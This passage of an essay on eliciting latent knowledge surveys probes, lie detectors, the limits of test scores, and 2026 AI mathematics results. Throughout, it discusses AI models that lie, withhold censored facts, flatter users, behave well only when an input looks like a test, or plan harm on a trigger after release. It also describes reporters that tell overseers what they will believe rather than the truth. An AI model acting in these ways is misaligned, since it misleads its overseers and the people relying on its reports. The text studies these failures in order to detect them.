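The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. The second is small if the probe is confident, so the probe can't minimize the loss by always giving 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The formula doesn't refer to human beliefs, so a method like this might avoid teaching a reporter what people would say.

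However, features other than truth can also satisfy the formula. Suppose a character in the prompt thinks the answer is "Yes". A probe that detects agreement with this character gives 1 for "Yes" and 0 for "No", whether or not the character is right. Its loss is 0, so it passes a consistency check that was meant to single out the truth. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues demonstrated this problem with real models. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, summarise their finding that CCS can easily pick out a prominent feature, such as a character's opinion or irrelevant extra words, instead of correctness. A probe that reports a character's opinion is similar to the human simulator, but simpler.

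CCS showed a related weakness on the quirky models. It recovered 54% of the gap when it used only Alice's easy questions, but 15% when it used all the questions, including Bob's. Because CCS needs no labels, it ought to benefit from being able to use every question.

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to overcome the problem with a stricter test. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make each other easy to predict. Let *D* be a set of questions *x*<sub>i</sub> with proposed labels *y*<sub>i</sub>. The method searches for labels with a high value of

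*U*(*D*) = *α* · Σ<sub>i</sub> log *P*(*y*<sub>i</sub> | *x*<sub>i</sub>, all the other labelled questions) − *I*(*D*),

where *P* is the language model's own probability, *I*(*D*) counts contradictions, and *α* sets the balance between the two.

For instance, "honesty is more harmless than lying" and its reverse cannot both be true, nor can "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests" and its reverse. If a model is given the label "true" for the claim about honesty, it will predict the same label for the claim about correct code. Labels that fit a single idea of harmlessness therefore score well. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one label at a time and repairs any contradictions. The researchers then train the model on its own labels.

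The experiments compared ICM with CCS and with training on labels from people or from the benchmarks. They used pretrained Llama 3 models, which had learned to predict text but had no training as assistants.

| Task | CCS | ICM | Training on other labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a solution to a school maths problem is correct | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Whether an answer avoids common misconceptions | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
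| Which of two responses is more helpful and harmless | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

Wen and colleagues at first suspected that these results were too good to be true, so they removed the correct labels from the data file and ran the method again. One of them also reproduced the findings with separate code. They could not rule out that the Llama models had seen parts of the benchmarks during pretraining, but they consider this less worrying because the method also worked on Anthropic's own training data. With that data, they trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet that on average matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on maths and code.

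One test of ICM comes close to the original purpose of ELK. The model had to pick which of two blog posts was more likely to be by a man. Five people were right 60% of the time on this task, and their labels for the training examples were right only 53.8% of the time. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, as good as training on correct labels. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the experimenters could check the result even though human readers could not do the task well.

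The researchers also designed a task to make ICM fail. They decided that a poem was better if it contained the word "sun", but told the model only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because it finds concepts that are already prominent in the model, and this arbitrary preference was not one of them. In ELK, however, the model's owner may not know whether truth is the prominent concept.

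Canavan and colleagues tested this more systematically, with Llama 3.1 models and a range of methods that use either no labels or labels only for an easier task. In place of ICM, they used a method that needs less compute and had labelled data about as accurately. They gave the models pairs of solutions to maths problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distracting feature to one at random. When the feature was a character agreeing with the solution, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For most methods, extra punctuation changed accuracy by less than 5 points and a different grammatical tense by less than 2. The researchers suggest that a person's opinion is more salient to the models than punctuation or grammar.

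In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. All the methods except one group of combined probes sorted the statements more by political leaning than by factual correctness.

Most methods also became poor at ranking safe computer commands above malicious ones when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. A probe trained only on comparing numbers did better, with an AUROC of 0.87 on the larger Llama model but only 0.67 on the smaller one. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, the methods' predictions were often about as confident for the opinions as for the maths. Combining several probes, or adding labels from an easy task, sometimes helped, but not reliably.

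The researchers admit that some of these datasets are artificial, and they did not test methods that retrain the whole model. The problem is still serious in practice because owners use such methods when no correct answers are available. If a method detects a character's opinion instead of what the model knows, nobody may notice until it fails badly.

Accuracy tests also don't measure whether a model's statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures this honesty separately from accuracy. Across many language models, larger ones were more accurate but not more honest.

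Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied models that already withhold knowledge, so they did not have to train models to do so. Chinese developers train their models to avoid or misrepresent topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, but the models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they still have the facts. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate 960 questions and took their 90 test questions from those that a Qwen3 model answered least accurately. They compiled over 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and checked them with another model. They then asked two Qwen3 models each question ten times.

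In these repeated interviews, the smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, correctly gave 26% of the facts. After training on general examples of honesty, it gave 73%. The training data did not mention the sensitive topics, so the additional facts must have come from the model. Another effective technique dropped the usual chat format and had the model complete a text in which an "Unbiased AI" corrects a censored one. The best prompt-only techniques also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique removed all the false answers.

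Having the model write the user's next line had worked very well on two of the secret-keeping models, but here it mostly failed and often made the answers less honest. This supports the suspicion that planted secrets are an imperfect substitute for real ones. It also means a technique's success on one kind of hidden knowledge poorly predicts its success on another.

Some techniques may work by disrupting the censorship rather than by making the model honest. Filling the prompt with unrelated conversations improved the answers, and so did training on ordinary chat data. Casademunt and colleagues acknowledge that the censorship may be weak. They were surprised by how well a model could detect its own false answers. When they presented an answer as if another model had written it, the censored model judged it almost as well as the uncensored one did. But when they asked the smaller Qwen3 model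 directly for a confession, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

Of these experiments, the censored models are the most natural example of a model that states falsehoods despite knowing the truth. But they learned the facts from text that people wrote, in concepts that people use. A model that worked out for itself how a vault's sensors fail would have no such text to draw on, so its reporter might have to translate what the model knows into human concepts rather than just stop withholding it.

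## Why good test scores describe average cases

In all the experiments on existing models, the researchers had the correct answers and held them back until scoring. But the owner of a SmartVault wants to know whether the reporter will tell the truth about plans that nobody can check.

### Which questions can be scored

An ordinary test set contains only questions that people can check, because marking an answer right or wrong requires ground truth. Suppose people can check 990 plans out of 1,000. A reporter that is right about all 990 gets a perfect score, even if it is wrong about the other 10.

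Planting knowledge in a model avoids part of this problem, because the experimenters know the answer from the start. But they can plant only what people already know and can put into words. They also have to confirm that the model believes what they planted. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can therefore build test models only if somebody can already detect those models' lies in some setting.

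A detector that reads the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the researchers' own 13 test models (guessing gives 0.5), partly because the researchers had chosen models with readable beliefs. Detectors that use activations or output probabilities scored 0.81 to 0.85 on lies the original models told under instruction, but 0.50 to 0.65 on the models trained to lie.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Google DeepMind researchers Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that anyone yet has the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception. They compare the problem to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably just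 reacting to the name. Whether a detector catches this model therefore doesn't show whether it would catch one that plans its deception.

Waiting can also reveal correct answers. Suppose the vault carries out 1,000 plans, and in 100 of them a thief leaves a perfect fake. Within a year, the owner discovers 60 of these thefts because somebody tries to sell the stolen diamond. The owner now has correct labels for 60 hard cases, but the other 40 thefts are still recorded as successes. An honest reporter therefore has 40 answers marked wrong, while a reporter that predicts what the owner will believe a year later gets a perfect score.

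### What 3,000 correct answers rule out

Suppose a reporter answers 3,000 independently drawn questions without an error. If its true error rate is *p*, the probability of making no errors is (1 − *p*)<sup>3,000</sup>. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.1%, so the owner can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1 in 1,000. For *n* questions, the limit is about 3/*n*.

Drug safety specialists call this the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that they use it when a trial shows no case of a suspected side effect, because the drug may still cause it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, adds that reviewers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects. Similarly, graders who cannot recognise a reporter's false answers will record no errors, however many there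 are.

The limit also assumes that the questions are independent. If the 3,000 questions are 100 variations on each of 30 situations, and a reporter gets all the variations on a situation right or all of them wrong, the owner has only 30 independent trials, and the limit is almost 10%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) notes that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while language models in use process billions a day. Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean a million failures per billion queries. Bringing the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a billion by sampling would take about 3 billion trials without a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that even this rate could produce many failures if more than a billion people ran AI agents continuously.

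Importance sampling needs fewer trials. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a version where researchers alter a model to make harmful outputs more common, then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose the altered model gives 50 harmful outputs in 500 attempts, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of them. The estimate for the original is then 50/500 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 10,000. The paper reports estimating probabilities of about this size from 500 samples. The method still requires somebody to recognise a harmful output, so it would not help with a fake diamond that fools everyone.

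All these figures describe the distribution that the testers sampled. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the example of a deceptive model that plans to cause harm when it sees one particular input after its release. Testers who cannot produce that input will not see the failure. A model could also cause harm at random. If the chance were 1 in 100,000 per decision, the model would have a 97% chance of passing 3,000 trials, but it would almost certainly cause harm at least once in a million decisions. ARC hopes to detect such risks through mechanistic estimates instead of sampling.

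### What search does to a low error rate

An average gives every plan the same weight, but the vault's search looks for plans with a particular property. If one plan in 10,000 fools the reporter, the reporter is right on 99.99% of plans. The chance that the search finds a plan that fools the reporter depends on how many plans it considers.

| Candidate plans | Expected number that fool the reporter | Chance of at least one |
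|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 1 million | 100 | Practically 100% |

The search may still choose a good plan. Suppose that most of the million candidates obviously fail, 1,000 protect the diamond, and 100 fool the reporter and look just as good as those 1,000. A random choice among the 1,100 attractive plans goes wrong about 9% of the time, or 900 times the average error rate. If the deceptive plans look slightly better than the honest ones and the search takes the highest-scoring plan, it goes wrong every time. Christiano thinks this could happen because, as he writes in *My research methodology*, a fiction on camera can look much better than any possible future.

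The AI safety researcher Scott Garrabrant makes the general point in *Optimization Amplifies*. A random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is greater than 4 only about 0.003% of the time. (Garrabrant gives 0.006%, which also counts numbers below −4.) But the largest of a million such numbers is almost certainly greater than 4.

He also shows that search can magnify a tiny error in the goal. Suppose we search random numbers between 0 and 1 for the one furthest from 0.499. If there are only ten numbers, the result may be near either end of the range, and much the same is true if we search for the one furthest from 0.501. If there are a million, the number furthest from 0.499 is almost certainly close to 1, but changing the goal to 0.501 almost certainly moves the result close to 0.

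*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports a related effect in experiments on many small simulated decision problems, where strongly optimising a substitute for the real goal quite often made the results worse. The researchers developed a rule for stopping early that provably avoids this but may give up some of the achievable reward. An owner could do something similar by letting the vault consider fewer plans.

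Training is also a search, and it can find weaknesses in how answers are judged. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained on a cheap labeller's judgements can learn to exploit the labeller's weaknesses, which increases the share of deceptive answers that a lie detector misses. As a remedy, the paper studies sending suspicious answers to a more discerning and more expensive labeller. The cheap labeller in this experiment usually preferred deceptive answers, so the result does not show that training would find a weakness that appears once in 10,000 cases.

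Testers can also use adversarial training, in which a team searches for inputs that make a model fail and developers train the model until those inputs no longer cause failures. This tests the model harder than a random sample would. The Alignment Research Center objects that users may later search with more resources than the team had, and that a capable model may behave well whenever an input looks like a test.

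### Different reporters with the same score

Even with no search and an arbitrarily large test, the score depends only on the answers to the questions in the test. If the test leaves out 20 yes-or-no questions, a reporter with a perfect score could answer them in any of 2<sup>20</sup> (1,048,576) ways, so two reporters with perfect scores can disagree about all 20.

The direct translator and the human simulator are such a pair if the 20 questions all concern thefts that people cannot detect. A larger test of the same kind makes the estimate for checkable questions more precise, but it still includes no undetectable thefts, so the error rate on those could be anything up to 100%.

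The owner needs some reason other than the score to prefer one reporter. If all 1,048,576 sets of answers were equally likely, a reporter with a perfect test record would still get only half the untested questions right on average. But neural networks are clearly useful on new inputs, so the possible sets of answers can't be equally likely for neural networks in general.

### The case for trusting measurements

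Networks generalise in regular ways, and developers depend on this whenever they release a model. Jones and colleagues, for example, estimate the probability *p* that each query in a small test produces a harmful output. For the riskiest query, −log *p* falls by roughly the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries produces a harmful output once in a million attempts, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. In base 10, −log *p* has then fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 queries will produce a harmful output about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest of 100,000 about once in 60.

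Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000. For requests about dangerous substances, 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is evidence about queries nobody had tried, but it depends on those queries coming from the same distribution as the original 900. The researchers also studied people who do not adapt their attempts to the model's responses.

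Smith and colleagues consider a similar hope for deception, that a detector trained on simple cases will also work on complex ones. They acknowledge that this strategy has succeeded in many areas of machine learning, but argue that finding out whether it succeeds here still requires some genuine complex cases. The results of Cooney and colleagues give some support to both sides. Across 31 models, with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four of their detectors tended to work better on more capable models when the lies were prompted. On models trained to lie, however, the detectors did worse than this trend would have predicted.

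Another defence is that the reporter's occasional errors are acceptable if each one does little harm. Christiano himself gives a version of it in *Low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Good average performance is then enough, because developers can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before it does serious damage. Unlike a vault with one irreplaceable diamond, a warehouse of cheap parcels might qualify if the owner counts the stock every month.

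Christiano's target for such a system is a total loss, compared with an aligned model, of at most the order of

*ρk*√*T*,

where *ρ* is the most that a single decision can cost, *k* is the number of decisions before new data affect the model, and *T* is the total number of decisions. Leaving out constant factors, suppose *ρ* is $10 and *k* is 100. After a million decisions, the limit is $1 million, or $1 per decision. After 100 million decisions, it is $10 million, or 10 cents per decision. If one decision could cost $1 billion, the same formula would allow a loss of $100 trillion after a million decisions, so it would offer no protection.

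The mathematical guarantee applies to a simpler class of problems than training neural networks, and Christiano expects it to hold only approximately for neural networks. It also assumes that the training signal correctly measures how bad each decision is. If the monthly count of parcels includes empty boxes, retraining will not correct the thefts. Christiano suspects that a good enough training signal would require something like knowing what the model knows, which is the ELK problem again. He adds that a world can be in serious danger even if every decision is low-stakes, because things may get worse in thousands of small steps that people do not understand.

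One later reviewer of the post was more optimistic and thought existing techniques had largely solved the low-stakes problem, though not with anything close to a formal proof. Even if the reviewer is right, that solution does not cover irreversible decisions.

The remaining argument is that demanding worst-case guarantees could distract researchers from failures that are common and easy to observe. Smith and colleagues mention chatbots that flatter users and may reinforce their delusions. Developers can measure this behaviour and probably reduce it with ordinary training, without deciding whether the chatbot intends to deceive. Cooney and colleagues likewise find it plausible that lie detectors will be one useful auditing tool among many, but they think current methods are far from justifying confident claims about what a model believes.

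*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* offers a way to decide where effort matters most. If the chance of disaster follows an S-shaped logistic curve as safety research advances, a little more research changes that chance most when it is near 50%, about 25 times as much as at 1% or 99%. A researcher who thinks disaster is unlikely therefore has reason to prepare for worse conditions than expected. But one who thinks it likely should prepare for better ones, so the argument does not favour worst-case work for everyone.

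Unlikely failures still matter, according to the same essay, because there may be a great many of them. If 100 independent failures each have a 1% chance of happening, the chance of at least one is 63%. Christiano expected applied work to receive orders of magnitude more investment than theory, even if someone found a very good algorithm on paper.

### How experiments can help with the worst case

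Experiments can supply real counterexamples to a training strategy. For example, probes trained on simple stories scored worse than guessing on stories with tampering, which settled whether such a failure was plausible. Researchers can also look for failures deliberately. Cooney and colleagues describe games in which a red team builds models that lie and a blue team tries to catch them. They consider training such models directly against the detectors an important next step. A red team that wins has produced an actual counterexample, but a blue team's win shows only that one red team, with limited time and skill, did not find one.

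Experiments can also measure the quantities that an argument on paper depends on. In *My research methodology*, Christiano expects most safety methods to depend on quantities like how easily a model learns to predict some aspect of human preferences. He would be "thrilled" to have a method that depended on a few clearly defined ones, because researchers could then study how they change as models grow.

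The penalty on computation time shows how this might work. In the invented example for that penalty, the human simulator always took 2 million steps, while the direct translator's steps grew in proportion to the predictor. Experimenters could train both kinds of reporter on purpose, using questions with known answers, and count the steps for predictors of 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion nodes. The direct translator would be 200 times as fast as the human simulator with the smallest predictor, but only twice as fast with the largest. If that trend continued, the penalty would favour the human simulator above 20 billion nodes. The forecast would be wrong if the pattern changed at larger sizes, so the argument on paper would also have to explain why the pattern should continue.

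## Whether any current system holds knowledge people cannot check

Christiano and colleagues did theoretical work partly because the models of 2021 were too weak for the experiments they wanted to run. In autumn 2026, OpenAI published mathematical proofs that specialists struggled to read, so current models may no longer be too weak for those experiments.

### How long a check takes

A model can know something people do not and still be easy to oversee. If it gives 83 and 97 as factors of 8,051, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, although finding them would take longer.

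Other claims take years to check. In 2013, the mathematician Harald Helfgott claimed to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the argument grew to more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed the proof in November 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

ELK is hard when people have to act on a claim before they can check it. If the SmartVault's owner has to approve a plan tonight, it does not help to learn next year that the diamond is a fake. Whether a fact is checkable therefore depends on the deadline. A journal editor can check a proof that takes two weeks to verify, but someone who has to act on it tomorrow can't.

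Even when people don't know a fact, there also has to be evidence, as in the game, that the model knows it and is not just guessing.

### Proofs with and without a computer's check

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced largely by an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. If the Lean code runs without errors, people can accept the conclusion without trusting the model.

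People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question, which can be fairly easy. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a model's claimed 199-page proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function, so a mathematician can examine those lines instead of the 199 pages. Someone has also independently repeated the computer check.

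Another manuscript is harder to assess. It addresses whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release, neither of which had been confirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote four days later.

Leech and colleagues estimate that 42% of the results had a formal proof, while Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that, according to an OpenAI representative, about 50% of the results were released without full verification. By any of these figures, about half the results or more rested on arguments that only a reader could check.

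Readers found OpenAI's mathematical results difficult to check. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, considered seven relevant and found only one formally verified. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician recounts that a senior colleague could not understand a paper on one of his favourite problems. The publicly available ChatGPT called at least one of the major results "a serious hallucination". If ChatGPT was wrong, people cannot rely on a weaker AI to check such results either.

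Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two needed. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says its own audit found the problems, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts with finding the error.

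For ELK, it matters more whether the model's activations marked the faulty step as wrong while the manuscript presented it as sound. That would be a real case of latent knowledge, but nobody has shown that it happened. Outsiders cannot inspect the activations of an unreleased model, and Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs came with the prompts and a short summary of the model's attempts.

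A successful computer check of a proof can leave its written explanation unchecked. In September, the same model had produced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, can break down in finite time. The model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and formalising and verifying it took another 17, according to OpenAI's figures in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Four weeks after the announcement, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked Lean code did not match the written paper. Hansen believes the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says the model may have found two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Mathematicians have good evidence that the theorem is true, but less evidence that the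 paper correctly explains why.

OpenAI's next major claim took longer to check. On 26 October, the company announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically sound. Five outside physicists checked that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem and declared themselves satisfied 15 days later. They said they "do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI had not yet released the written proof to other mathematicians.

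In all these cases, people can check the claim once they have the proof. Checking may take days or weeks with Lean code, but a major result can take months or years without it. Somebody might have to act on an unchecked manuscript in the meantime, but that situation would be the hard case only if there were also evidence that the model knew whether its argument was sound.

### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

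Better evidence of what a model knows comes from chess. AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples, and became far stronger than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its activations for patterns that accompany a plan of several moves. They kept the patterns that contained information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human games, and that another AI could learn from examples and use.

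In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero instead moves it to a square where a pawn can attack it, provoking the pawn to advance, and then retreats the bishop. The pawn's advance weakens the protection of Black's king, which in one continuation makes a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing its calculations.

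Four grandmasters tried to solve 12 or 16 such puzzles each, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Their scores rose from 0% to 42%, 33% to 58%, 25% to 42% and 38% to 44%, the last a gain of one puzzle out of 16. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty. All four players saw the solutions, so some or all of the improvement could have come from practice or an easier second set.

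Schut and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. In chess, that is a reasonable substitute for the truth because AlphaZero is so strong and players can test a move by playing on. They chose chess partly because ground truth is much easier to validate there than in science or medicine.

There is also good evidence that AlphaZero uses concepts of this kind. In a test with familiar strategic themes, strengthening a theme's pattern inside the network made AlphaZero better at puzzles about that theme.

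However, the search discarded concepts that the other AI could not learn, so it could find unfamiliar knowledge within people's reach but would probably have missed knowledge beyond it. In the peer-reviewed version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) stress that they did not know in advance what the knowledge was. In ELK, by contrast, the SmartVault's owner starts with a specific question about a diamond and needs a true answer.

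### Predictions that an experiment can confirm

Biologists can often check a prediction later by experiment. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shape of a protein, which a laboratory can then measure. In CASP, a recurring contest, teams submit predictions for proteins whose measured shapes are not yet public, and independent assessors compare the predictions with the measurements. These comparisons don't check predictions for proteins that nobody measures, or the reasons behind any prediction. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues imagined a future in which training large networks is the best way to do biology, and people may understand nothing about those networks except that they predict well.

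AlphaFold's training rewards it for outputting the correct shape of a protein, though, so that shape is not latent knowledge. People would need a reporter to learn facts that a model's output leaves out. Suppose a model predicts how patients' blood tests will change on a new drug. To do this, it might have to work out that the drug is slowly damaging an organ, even though nobody asked it about organs. Later blood tests could confirm all its forecasts without the doctors learning of the damage.

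Confirming a prediction can show little about whether the reasoning behind it is sound. In physics, experiments had confirmed predictions from Yang–Mills theory with great accuracy long before OpenAI announced its proof that the theory is mathematically sound.

### The experiment that would replace the game

An experiment can replace a round of the game only if a model demonstrably knows a fact that its overseers cannot yet determine, and the truth becomes known later. A hypothetical laboratory case shows how an experiment could meet these conditions.

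A model uses pictures of cell cultures to forecast how fast each culture will grow and how acidic its liquid will become. Some cultures contain a microbe too small to see in the pictures. The microbe slows growth and makes the liquid more acidic, whereas a shortage of nutrients only slows growth.

1. The experimenters freeze a sample of every culture. An outside laboratory tests the samples for the microbe and keeps the results sealed.
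2. Experts get the same pictures, plenty of time and any AI assistance the training strategy allows. The experimenters select a test set on which the experts do no better than guessing.
3. The experimenters look for evidence of knowledge in the model's forecasts. If it forecasts only slow growth, it may have assumed a shortage of nutrients. If it also forecasts rising acidity, it has probably recognised the microbe.
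4. They train a reporter to say whether a culture is contaminated, using only cultures that people can label with confidence. Then they stop training and record its answers on the test set.
5. The laboratory reveals its results.

Suppose the test set has 200 cultures that all look clean, but 100 contain the microbe. The model's forecasts indicate the microbe in 80 of these. A direct translator reports contamination in all 80, while a human simulator reports none because the cultures would look clean to a person. The other 20 contaminated cultures provide little evidence about the reporter, since the model may not have detected the microbe there. An ordinary accuracy score would include them and give the direct translator 90% and the human simulator 50%.

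Each set of sealed results works only once. After the laboratory reveals them, researchers can adjust their methods to fit.

First Proof, a mathematics challenge from early 2026, had part of this design. Experts set ten research problems to which they already had solutions, and at least a couple of these had been open for years. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that attempts were hard to verify without expert review. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim*, OpenAI said after feedback from experts that at least five of its model's attempts were likely correct, but one that had inspired confidence turned out to be wrong.

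| Candidate | Evidence that the model knows | Can overseers tell at first? | Where the truth comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| October manuscripts without Lean code | None that it recognised its own errors | Often not | Later formal proofs and expert review |
| First Proof | None that it recognised its own errors | Not without experts | The setters' solutions and expert review |
| AlphaZero's concepts | Its strong play and the test with familiar themes | Often not, until they see its calculations | Further play and analysis |
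| Protein shapes | Accurate predictions | Not before measurement | Laboratory measurements |

None of these cases tested a reporter on facts the model had left out. The October manuscripts would suit such a test if OpenAI gave researchers access to the model. They could train a reporter on arguments that people had already checked, then ask it which of the remaining arguments contained a mistake. OpenAI has promised to add formal proofs as it obtains them, and researchers could check the reporter's answers against these. They would also need separate evidence that the model had recognised a given mistake, and failure to formalise an argument would not prove the argument wrong.

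Unsuccessful attempts would be useful too, because some may contain plausible arguments that the model had reason to doubt. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI published results on only 372. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has called on OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve.

### Whether models are still too weak

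In mathematics, it is no longer rare for a model to work out something its evaluators could not. The model behind the Navier–Stokes proof found a solution in less than four days, and checking the Yang–Mills result took about two weeks. A delay of that length suits an experiment, because the overseers do not know the correct answer when the reporter responds, but the researchers do not have to wait years to score the response. The laboratory design does not obviously require an ability that current models lack.

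The objection is that all these facts can be checked without trusting the model. In mathematics, such checks are becoming much faster. In September 2026, a group of Anthropic's AI agents took 11 days to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and by November Anthropic said it could do this in 30 hours. Axiom Math, a startup, announced a formal version of the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. According to Quanta Magazine, the company says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process.

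This progress would not help the SmartVault's owner much. Lean can check whether a theorem follows from axioms, but it cannot check a physical fact such as whether a diamond is in a room. The mathematical problems were also stated in concepts people already had. Nobody selected the proofs for their ability to fool readers, whereas the SmartVault's search may select a plan because it fools people.

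A list of confirmed cases is also biased, because people usually learn that a model knew better by finding out the truth themselves. Knowledge they can never check will not appear on the list, so the lack of a confirmed hard case is only weak evidence that no current model has such knowledge.

Models now seem capable enough for some experiments of this kind, but those experiments still concern facts that somebody can eventually establish. If a model's concepts have no human equivalent, or a plan hides the truth permanently, researchers still cannot learn the correct answer later and score a reporter against it.
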